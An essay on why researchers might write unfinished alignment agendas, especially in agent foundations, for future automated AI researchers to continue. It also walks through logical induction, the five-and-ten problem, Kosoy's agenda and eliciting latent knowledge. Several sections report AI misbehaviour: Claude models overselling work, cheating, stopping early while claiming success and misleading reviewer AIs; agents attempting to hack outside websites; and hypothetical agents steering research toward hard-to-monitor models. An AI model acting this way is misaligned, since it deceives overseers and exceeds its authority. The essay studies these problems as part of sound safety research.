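# Writing unfinished alignment research agendas so future AI researchers can continue them

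## Research agendas, automated researchers and short timelines

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It covers today's chatbots and coding agents, as well as systems that may one day outthink the people in charge of them. Alignment is part of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large, unintended negative effects on the world. An alignment researcher might look for ways to catch a model that deceives its users, or study how a person can supervise a system whose work is too long or difficult for them to check.

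Researchers in the field often work within a research agenda, a written account of a question, why it matters, what they have worked out so far and what to try next. Machine unlearning, the attempt to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, is a typical example. The question is whether developers can remove a model's knowledge of, say, virology or hacking and leave the rest intact. This matters because removing that knowledge should cost much less than training a new model without it. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, lists 18 pieces of work on unlearning, along with a critique arguing that the existing tests are inconclusive. Readers have to look for next steps in the papers themselves, such as one by Fazl Barez and colleagues on open problems in unlearning.

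Plenty of alignment research never reaches this state. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work that outsiders struggle to follow, but says it mostly failed and that its review largely captures "things you can write a paper on already". When ideas are kept in private documents and a few people's heads, anyone else has much less to continue.

### Slow theory and quick tests

Researchers can test an idea about unlearning on a current model right away, which isn't true of a lot of alignment research. They train the model to forget a subject, question it on that subject, then retrain it a little to see whether the knowledge comes back. The test may be a poor one, as the critique alleges, but it gives a result that suggests the next experiment.

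Agent foundations offers no such quick return. This is theoretical alignment research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of its world. Textbook decision theory puts the agent outside the problem. The agent has a list of actions, assigns each outcome *o* a probability given each action *a*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

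The sum runs over all outcomes, and U(*o*) measures how good each one is. Unlike the agent in this formula, an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It runs on hardware in that world, its developers can copy and alter it, and its picture of the world must fit into a small part of that world.

The formula runs into problems in a game between two copies of one program, each on a separate machine. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A program that treats its twin's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the twin does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both copies then defect and get 1 point each. A program that accounts for its twin running the same code, and so making the same choice, will cooperate and get 3.

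Decision theorists disagree about which way of reasoning is right in general. The disagreement stems from a question about what "if I chose otherwise" means for deterministic code that will only ever make one choice. Running the two copies shows how many points they collect, but not which meaning an AI system should use when it deals with people, rival systems and its own successors.

This kind of research advances by refining definitions. Someone proposes a definition, others look for cases it gets wrong, and the proposer revises it. After some years, this may lead to a theorem. A few specialists judge the result, but it can remain unclear for even longer whether it will help anyone build a safer system.

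### How an automated researcher works

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments or writes proofs, and iterates with little human help. It is built around a language model with tools for reading files and running programs. Software returns each result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, each agent had a sandbox (a closed-off computer workspace), a forum it shared with the other agents, a store for its code and a remote server that returned a score for each idea.

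In each round of work, the agent typically starts by reading a brief from the people in charge, which states the problem and may suggest a starting point, along with relevant earlier papers and notes. It proposes a method, writes the code and runs it, often on something small first, because a failed pilot wastes little time and computation. It submits the outcome and receives a score or, if it has written a proof, a result from a proof checker. It records what it tried and what happened, including failures, so that neither it nor the other agents repeat the attempt. It repeats this cycle for hours or days.

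How long people can leave this loop alone depends mostly on the score. Anthropic picked a problem with an unusually good one. A weak model acts as teacher, and its answers, mistakes and all, serve to train a stronger model. The weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for a future AI system that has outstripped them. Let *w* be the teacher's accuracy, *s* the strong model's accuracy after these lessons, and *c* the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers instead. The score is the share of the gap that the lessons recover:

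(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the strong student model could get at most 80%, and the method being tested brings it to 75%. The method has closed 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so it scores 0.75. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reached its full 80%. A problem like this is outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score success on it as often as the agent needs, without human judgment.

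Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning that their results can be assessed only by human judgement, which is open to dispute. Anthropic's example is scoping a research project. An agent asked to turn "find out whether this model hides its reasoning" into something two people could finish in three months will produce a plan that looks sensible, but two experienced supervisors may well disagree about whether it is any good. Carrying out the plan would take three months and might still not settle who was right. A server therefore can't give the agent a score to improve that both supervisors would trust. Anthropic concedes that most alignment problems are less neat than the one it chose, and holds that fuzzy problems are more common in alignment research than in research on making models more capable.

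Theory and experiments both include a mix of gradable and fuzzy tasks. If an agent proves that, under some exact definition of "if I chose otherwise", the two copies in the game always cooperate, a proof checker can confirm every line of the proof. People still have to judge whether the definition captures what they wanted to know, and much of the difficulty in agent foundations lies in that judgement. Experiments also require judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a test of unlearning really measures forgetting.

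### How much of the research AI does

The goal of automating alignment research predates the tools for doing it. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year, but by 2025 Arb Research listed "make AI solve it", the use of existing models to improve and align later ones, as a separate agenda with funding from most of the industry.

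Alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put the verb in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and it does need some care. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, people supervised the work, and the figure covers all AI research and development, of which alignment is one part. Still, a rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months is very fast, and the ratings would have to be enormously wrong for there to have been no growth.

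Which part of the work AI has taken on also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees move up as they gain experience. Early on, they carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude had gone furthest in writing code. As of May 2026, it wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

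OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents there do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets that figure as a measure of how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

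All of these figures come from the companies. The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

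The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the speed-up extends to fuzzy work such as choosing and framing problems.

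### Short timelines and the handoff

"Short timelines" are forecasts that AI able to do most research will arrive within a few years. Leaders of several large AI companies make such forecasts. OpenAI reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2025, Arb Research collected lab leaders' forecasts for the full automation of AI research. The earliest date was mid-2027, though one range extended to 2035. These forecasters are trying to build the technology and benefit when investors believe in it, so their forecasts alone are weak evidence. Measurements from 2026 give the forecasts some support, mainly for work that a computer can grade.

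Dates like these make slow theoretical research hard to plan. A programme in agent foundations that needs fifteen years of human work and starts in 2026 would still be in its early stages when such a system arrived. The labs also have few safety staff to assign to it. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compares. One response is to drop work that cannot produce useful results in time and concentrate on what researchers can test on today's models.

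Another response to short timelines is to plan for a handoff, in which AI systems take over work on an agenda that people began. If a handoff is coming, the people who start an agenda may not need to finish it. For this reason, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in April 2025 that slow alignment research is still worth doing. The handoff may well be gradual. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI first took on specified tasks, while people still chose which problems to work on. A research agenda records that choice, the reasons for it and the progress so far.

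## The argument for writing an agenda nobody has time to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, made his case for slow research on 9 April 2025, when short timelines could mean very short ones. That month Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI, from 2027 to 2028. Nesov did not dispute dates like these. His post is three paragraphs long, and the argument in it comes down to four premises:

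1. AI that can continue alignment research will arrive while it still matters what people tell it to study.
2. People can point that AI at a line of research by giving it text.
3. How well they can point it depends on how well somebody already understands that line of research.
4. Where no such text exists, the AI's own judgement decides more of what it studies.

If all this holds, someone who moves a forty-year problem forward by two years has done something useful, even if no person ever does the other thirty-eight. Nesov thought the argument mattered most for agent foundations and decision theory. He contrasted them with interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is hostile. Both could plausibly produce useful results soon, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument.

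Nesov described current human research as "the data for aligning the early AI-assisted or AI-driven alignment research efforts". Developers align a chatbot partly with examples of the answers they want from it. Agendas would similarly help align a research effort, since they record which questions people thought worth asking and why. Nesov seems to have been thinking more of prompts than of training. Someone who has worked on decision theory for years can write a better prompt for a future AI than someone who has only heard that the subject is important, and has more reason to think the prompt is good.

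This argument doesn't require much confidence in long timelines, which is unusual for a defence of slow research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sets out the normal method, which is to weight each timeline by its probability and by how much one could achieve if it came true. If a theory needs fifteen years of human work and a researcher sees a 10% chance of having that long, the researcher can count only a tenth of the finished theory's value. On Nesov's argument, the work also has some value in the other 90% of cases, because an AI would continue from wherever people had got to.

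### How long people will choose the questions

AI systems already continue research that people began, so part of the first premise has come true since 2025. The rest of the premise concerns who sets the direction. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety company Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the handoff to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. From what the companies have published, they find that decision-making, which includes setting the direction, has been handed over least. In one Anthropic project, which came very close to the situation Nesov described, the agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only meaningful job left for a person.

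The time left for this work may be short. Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect a complete handoff in 2027 or 2028, with nobody directing, reviewing or authorising the work. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself, unaided, when someone asks. The forecasting group behind AI 2027 moved its own dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

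Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If they are right, text written before the period starts becomes more valuable, because nobody will want to spend three months out of six working out what a theory of decisions is supposed to explain. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, rejects the forecast because it expects weak institutions to hold automated alignment research back more than any lack of intelligence.

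People may also keep some say over research for longer than the companies' dates suggest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a late stage of automation in which agents propose whole new research programmes. People then act rather like a funding body, evaluating results, steering at a high level and deciding who gets resources. A funder with a written account of the problem can at least compare the proposals with it.

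### Knowing what to ask for

The premise that pointing requires understanding predates Nesov's post. John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who hope AI will solve alignment for them to the client in a comedy sketch, who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this. A less honest expert would hand over a drawing and the client would accept it, which is worse because a client who can't see a failure won't try to fix it.

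Wentworth expected the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck in handing alignment research to AI, and thought cleverer arrangements of AI systems would do little about it. He also expected partial understanding to help. A client who has learned only that three lines on a flat sheet can't all be perpendicular to each other still doesn't know what to order, but will no longer order three such lines. Nesov's argument depends on partial understanding being useful, because an unfinished agenda can offer only that.

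A later review posted under Wentworth's essay objected that he had left out the main hope of the people he was criticising, which is that checking an idea is easier than having it. A client who can recognise a good answer needs less understanding beforehand, though how much less depends on the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating work that experiments can check, but less so about work closer to philosophy, which is harder to evaluate and where people's own record looks worse. Agent foundations contains a lot of this more philosophical work, so Wentworth's worry applies most strongly to the research Nesov wanted to defend, as does the case for understanding more of it before the handoff.

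### What an agenda adds

An agenda can be useful without being worth anyone's time to write. Nesov didn't put numbers on this, but his reasoning fits a short formula:

V = *p* × (*W*₁ − *W*₀) − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that an AI takes up the agenda, *W*₁ is the worth of the AI's work if it does, *W*₀ is the worth of the work it would have done without the agenda, and *C* is the worth of the best other use of the author's time. The difference in the brackets is how much the agenda improves the AI's work. Even a rough agenda may add a great deal if the AI would otherwise have wasted a year, but no agenda, however brilliant, adds anything if the AI would have found the same questions by itself.

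Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 5, since who would run the agenda and what else its author could be doing are separate disputes. (*C* may be falling for some people. *You should delay engineering heavy research* argues that AI will soon let later projects overtake earlier ones, so people lose less by putting off a big engineering project than they used to.) The numbers below are invented, and describe three hypothetical AI systems that might receive an agenda on what "if I chose otherwise" means for a program playing against its own copy.

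| The AI (invented numbers) | *W*₁, with the agenda | *W*₀, without it | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes well and judges well | 84 | 80 | −3 |
| Executes well but judges badly | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Does neither well | 4 | 2 | −4 |

An AI that is good at both recognizing important questions and making progress on them would have recognized this one without the agenda. The agenda saves it a few false starts, which isn't enough to justify the author's effort. An AI that is good at neither can't make progress on the problem however carefully somebody explains it.

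The agenda is worth most to an AI that executes well but judges badly. Without it, the AI might prove forty correct theorems about a definition nobody needs instead of applying the same skill to a problem that matters. The agenda is still worth more to this AI even if the numbers change quite a lot. *p* could fall to 0.1 before V reached zero, whereas V for the AI with good judgement would be −1 even if *p* were 1.

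If the work of the AI with good judgement were worth a hundred times as much, 8,400 with the agenda and 8,000 without, the same 5% improvement would give V = 195. Somebody who expects AI research to be that productive has reason to write an agenda even for an AI with good judgement, although an AI with poor judgement would still gain far more from one.

One reader of Nesov's post, avturchin, extended the argument to research on ageing, where much of the work is following slow changes in the body for years. No AI can go back and take ten years of measurements that nobody took, so early work on ageing saves time that AI can't make up. But an AI could well repeat two years of a theorist's thinking in an afternoon, so the case for early work on agent foundations, unusually, has to rest mainly on improving what the AI chooses to think about.

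*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, found that both optimists and sceptics distinguished executing research from coming up with the ideas behind it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of the interviewees said that producing many ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. An AI that can produce ideas but struggles to judge them gains the most from an agenda. This weakness may not last. In an Anthropic test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score for choosing the next research step, measured against a human researcher's choice, rose from 51% to 64% in five months.

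In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith proposes automating checkable research first and then using the results to automate conceptual research. If that worked, the AI that took up decision theory would already judge well, and Nesov's argument would be much weaker. The plan is weakest at the step from checkable to conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues note that one can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task if one can't evaluate performance on that task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), among the best evidence that checkable research can be automated, warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. Having an agenda ready is a sensible hedge in case the plan stalls before it reaches conceptual research.

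### Adding a bad option to the list

In the table, a person gives an agenda to the AI and tells it to start work. Nesov also wrote that agendas change the mix of legible directions someone could hand off. Adding directions to that mix helps only if whoever chooses among them does so sensibly.

Suppose there are two written directions, one worth 60 and one worth 20, and the AI picks between them at random. On average it gets 40. Somebody now adds an agenda worth 10. The average falls to 30, although both of the old directions are still there. A good judge would have ignored the newcomer and taken the 60. In general, if there are *n* directions with an average worth of *m*, adding one worth *x* changes a random chooser's expected result by

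(*x* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

Here that is (10 − 40) / 3, a loss of 10. An agenda worth 90 would have added about 17. So when the chooser picks at random, a new agenda helps only if it is worth more than the average of those already on the list. Some choosers do worse than random. An AI drawn to whatever is longest or sounds most profound might pick the agenda worth 10 every time.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, similarly warned that feeding current agent foundations research to future AIs might entrench bad ideas, since he doubted that the research is heading in the right direction. He suggested giving them less guidance of higher quality, perhaps on methods or verification. This is a good objection to publishing agendas and hoping that an AI finds them. It is weaker when a person who understands the problem assigns the agenda. That person can also be wrong, though, and an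 AI with poor judgement, which gains the most from a good assignment, is also the least able to notice a bad one.

### An AI with aims of its own

Kabir Kumar, replying to Nesov, suggested a better title would say that under short timelines, the value of long-horizon research lies in prompting future AIs. He then objected that this relies on a fallacy, the assumption that AI powerful enough to help massively will have little agency. A commenter called TAG answered that such AI is possible because current AIs are already like that.

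This was a fair answer in April 2025, but it is weaker now. Agents work on research problems for days, and Pistillo and colleagues report that agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies in 2026. But "agentic" can mean either acting for a long time without help or pursuing something other than the task. An AI has to be agentic in the first sense to take up an agenda, since a system that waits for instructions after every step can't continue anyone's research. Kumar's objection applies only if the AI also has aims other than the task.

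If it does, it would probably do worse work on the agenda, which lowers *W*₁. But an AI with bad aims can do more damage if it also chooses its own topic. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers its company towards the kinds of model that people will find hardest to monitor, or approves safety experiments that waste resources. Such damage lowers *W*₀, possibly by more than *W*₁ falls. People who suspect their AI of having its own aims should therefore be reluctant to let it choose the question, which makes Kumar's objection a weaker reason against writing agendas than it first appears.

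### Research that suits people but not AI

A commenter called Mis-Understandings pointed out that the strategy relies on the same approaches being fruitful for people and for AI. David Manheim, who had strongly agreed with Nesov, asked what this ruled out. Mis-Understandings replied that there might be approaches only an AI would think of, and that there might also be research people should keep for themselves, such as looking for gaps in tokenization (how a model splits text into pieces before processing it) or finding ways to hide things from AI. Mis-Understandings also included anything hard to explain or judge, because people ought to trust an AI researcher's good faith less than a human's. Manheim accepted the examples but thought all of them were still worth investigating with AI, to a higher standard.

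Approaches that only an AI would think of affect *W*₀. An agenda could lead a capable AI away from a better approach that no person had imagined. The loss is small if the AI has poor judgment but may be large if its judgment is good, so the agenda's author should want the AI to be free to say when it sees a better approach.

Work that is hard to explain or judge is a bigger problem for Nesov's argument, because agent foundations has a lot of it. Manheim's higher bar seems right here, but it amounts to a condition on the argument, which is that the agenda must leave people able to tell whether the AI's answer is any good. Mis-Understandings reached much the same view, writing that on short timelines the most important things to have are a framework for verifying an approach and some information about whether it can eventually work.

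They also argued that automated research may grow more by adding copies of an AI than by making each copy faster. A thousand copies can work on a thousand separate questions at once, but they are little help with a chain of twenty steps in which each step depends on the one before. If an agenda consists of such a chain, people who finish even a few steps early save time that extra copies could not easily save later.

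### An AI nobody can trust

Haiku rejected the idea, arguing that the AI Nesov wants to recruit is misaligned and untrustworthy, and that AI is becoming harder to correct as it becomes more powerful. Haiku also argued that safety research is already far behind capabilities research and would fall behind even if the two started level. Haiku thought the argument mainly made people feel better about what they were already doing, and that governance was both necessary and sufficient to prevent disaster. Kajus was more sympathetic, but said the idea depended entirely on people being able to trust the future AI and be confident that it is trying to help, which Kajus considered a big "if".

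The evidence about this is better now than it was in 2025. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that on large or hard-to-check tasks, the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very difficult tasks they quite often cheated. Their write-ups sometimes misled other AIs that reviewed the work. On conceptual tasks, the models seemed to him to barely try.

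That supports Haiku on the kind of work that agent foundations needs. But Greenblatt doubted that coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage caused the behaviour. He thought the cause was more like a drive to appear successful, which he attributed mainly to training that rewards work for looking good to a grader. He also estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for tasks like the ones he was then giving the models, but he thought it very likely to persist for tasks on which experts disagree.

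Even an AI that tries to solve alignment may make innocent mistakes. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, suspects that these could be more dangerous than a lack of effort, since people notice laziness and overselling even on easy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such mistakes to go unnoticed. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people catch, and some of an AI's errors will be unlike anything a human researcher would do. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

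Nesov's argument can survive some distrust of the AI, but not total distrust. If an AI will sabotage any work it is given, nobody should give it an agenda, V is −*C*, and Haiku is right that the author should do something else. If it works hard where people can check the results and bluffs where they can't, people can still use it to prove theorems from a definition they have judged for themselves. Letting the AI choose the question as well would require more trust, on the kind of task where Greenblatt found AIs least reliable.

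## What an unfinished agenda can hold, from a problem list to a hopeless programme

People can ask an AI they don't trust to prove theorems from a definition only if somebody has produced a definition worth using, and for many alignment questions nobody has. An agenda may contain anything from a page of questions to half a theory, and what an AI can do with it depends on what it contains.

| In the agenda | What it is | What an AI can do with it |
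|---|---|---|
| List of questions | What people want to know, without a method | Work on what people chose instead of choosing for itself |
| Reason the question matters | What the answer is for | Tell whether a changed version of the question would still be useful |
| Deconfused concept | A definition that has survived attempts to break it | Prove things about the intended idea instead of a lookalike |
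| Formal conjecture | An exact statement that nobody had settled when they wrote it down | Search for a proof or a counterexample |
| Partial result | A theorem or method that solves part of the problem | Start from there, and see which assumptions to weaken |
| Record of failed attempts | What people tried and why it didn't work | Skip those attempts, and test new ideas against the old objections |

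A list of questions is the easiest of these to write and gives the least direction. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of open problems from its alignment researchers. One was whether a model has drives, goals, values or preferences, and if so, which. Anthropic admitted that many questions of this sort are "vague or ill-defined". An AI given this question learns that people care about models' goals, but must decide for itself what counts as a goal. A goal could be what the model reports when asked, or what best predicts its behaviour. Two AI researchers could choose different definitions and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

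Deconfusion means restating a vague question like this one in clear concepts, which has to happen before anyone can answer it.

### The chance that a digit of π is a 7

Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory forbids this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B)

If the digit is a 7, that is a fact of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If it isn't a 7, by similar reasoning the probability of a 7 must be 0. The theory allows doubt about a coin toss but not about the result of a calculation, because it describes a reasoner who has already finished every calculation.

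I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later researchers mostly listed properties that a sensible reasoner should have, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collected 17 of them. For instance, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone has proved or refuted either. An AI with this list could have checked proposals against it, but it would still have had to guess what counted as a solution, because the researchers themselves weren't sure.

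Garrabrant and colleagues made the question precise by framing it as betting. They treated Pₙ(φ), the reasoner's probability for a sentence φ on day *n*, as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A slow process publishes theorems, and Dₙ is the set it has published by day *n*. A trader is a program that places an order Tₙ each day, computed in time polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also vary smoothly with the prices. Without that condition, no price would work for a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents", because the share would be a bargain below 50 cents and worthless at or above it.

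Let W be any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems published so far. W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is then the trader's net worth on day *n* if W is right, counting cash spent and received. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of all these values,

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, and W fits Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

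Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that, in the worst case, are worth nothing. A proof appears on day 10, and from then on every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Because the trader can never lose more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

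Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the definition. They also proved that if the truth of a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … looks random to fast methods, and a share *p* of them are true, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches *p*. For example, the probability given to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10%, if the digits are hard to predict. If every sentence in the series has a proof and a program can write the sentences out quickly, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs take to appear. Otherwise a trader could forever keep buying shares below $1 and collecting the difference once the proofs appear.

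The best evidence that "no fast trader can exploit it" captures what people meant by sensible belief is how much follows from the definition. Its inventors designed it to satisfy only two of the 17 properties: that a computer can calculate the beliefs, and that exploiting them is hard in practice. Ten more turned out to follow. An AI with the definition can ask questions that nobody could have asked before, such as which of these properties still hold if traders get less computing time, and a proof checker can check its answers.

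Garrabrant and colleagues rightly call this "a partial solution". The guarantees hold only in the long run, so they imply nothing about the 87,653rd digit. The algorithm is far too slow to use and has no method for selecting which questions to work on. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true, and an agent needs such answers when it considers actions it isn't going to take.

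### An agent that takes the smaller banknote

That gap is central to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what nobody understands about agents that are part of the world they act on. Logical uncertainty was still among its open problems, three years after *Logical Induction*. The survey is mostly informal, but it contains one very precise example, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note.

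The agent knows its own code and the code of its small universe, which pays the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5 I get *x*, and if I take $10 I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough will take the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

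Let P be the sentence "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, since the agent did get $5 and the rest of P is about something that never happens, which ordinary logic counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove that too. Löb's theorem covers exactly this situation. With □ for "it is provable that",

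□(□P → P) → □P

If one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant also record why the obvious repairs fail. Making the agent a little unsure of what it will do, a common suggestion, fails because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still go wrong in the same way within that 95%. If its only doubt is that a cosmic ray might hit its circuits, it may reject the better option because it associates choosing that option with being broken. Another repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random and learn from the results, but this teaches it what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's code might tolerate one random theft but would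 never hire a guard who steals by policy.

An AI without this record could easily spend its first week on randomness. With the record, it can test each new idea against the cosmic ray and security guard examples before it tries to prove anything. It still can't look up which beliefs about untaken actions are correct. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether any are, and point out that people reliably take the $10 by a method nobody has managed to write down.

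Much of the work since then has tried to state the failures precisely. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Researchers had often claimed that it fails as a model of an agent inside its world. Wyeth and Hutter set out to state these failures formally and prove that they happen, mainly in a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. An AI continuing this work can build on theorems instead of informal claims, though theorems about how one model fails do not yet provide a model that works.

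### A false conjecture about what an agent wants

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, also starts from AIXI, but with much more mathematics and dozens of separate research directions. She aims for a general theory of intelligent agents that is good enough to prove that a particular design is aligned. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), she explained infra-Bayesianism, one of the agenda's main parts, as a response to non-realizability, where the true environment isn't among the possibilities an agent can consider. Any agent smaller than its world likely faces this problem. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and plans as though an opponent called Murphy will choose the worst one.

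Another research direction in the agenda is inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that if the same behaviour is ideal, in AIXI's sense, for two computable utility functions, then the functions are locally equivalent. Roughly, around any possible history, one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other.

A reader asked what would happen if someone changed a utility function only in places the agent never goes. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". Suppose an agent always turns left. One utility function gives 1 for turning left and up to ½ for turning right, depending on what happens next, while another gives 1 for left and always 0 for right. Turning left is best under both, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it cares what happens after a right turn. A comment under the post then argued that another version of the conjecture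 also fails, and Kosoy added a note to the agenda saying that other versions might still be true.

Because the conjecture was exact, a stranger could find the mistake and everyone could agree that it was one. An AI could have found it too. Repairing the conjecture is harder, and doing it well depends on knowing why Kosoy posed it. Kosoy wants to infer a person's goals so that an AI can pursue them much better than the person does, and such an AI will reach situations the person never reached. Requiring the two functions to match only on histories that the agent's behaviour can produce would ignore those situations. An AI that had only the conjecture might prove this weaker version and stop there.

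One remaining confusion in the agenda was where an agent begins and ends. A person's inputs might be the light on the retina or the signals at the edge of the brain, and Kosoy didn't know how her theory would settle this for humans. Such confusions sometimes clear up. In 2023, one branch of the agenda implied a constraint on values that she called bizarre, but according to a later note, there is a seemingly satisfactory solution.

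In LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, which opened at the end of 2024, one reviewer wrote that the agenda had more "shovel-ready open problems than researchers". New results were still coming out. Kosoy's Alignment Forum page includes *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), on learning with models that link each decision to a set of probability distributions. Nesov's argument is nearly at its strongest for an agenda like this, which has many exact problems and too few people to work on them.

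### A diamond that may not be there

Most current language models are nothing like AIXI, and the third agenda is about trained neural networks. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The predictor might represent the theft internally. The problem is to train a second system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internals and answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

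The exact part of the agenda concerns why the obvious training method can fail. People can train the reporter only on cases *x* where they know the answer, *y*(*x*). One possible reporter, D, translates what the predictor knows. Another, H, works out what a person watching the video would believe. In every training case where the person isn't fooled,

D(*x*) = H(*x*) = *y*(*x*)

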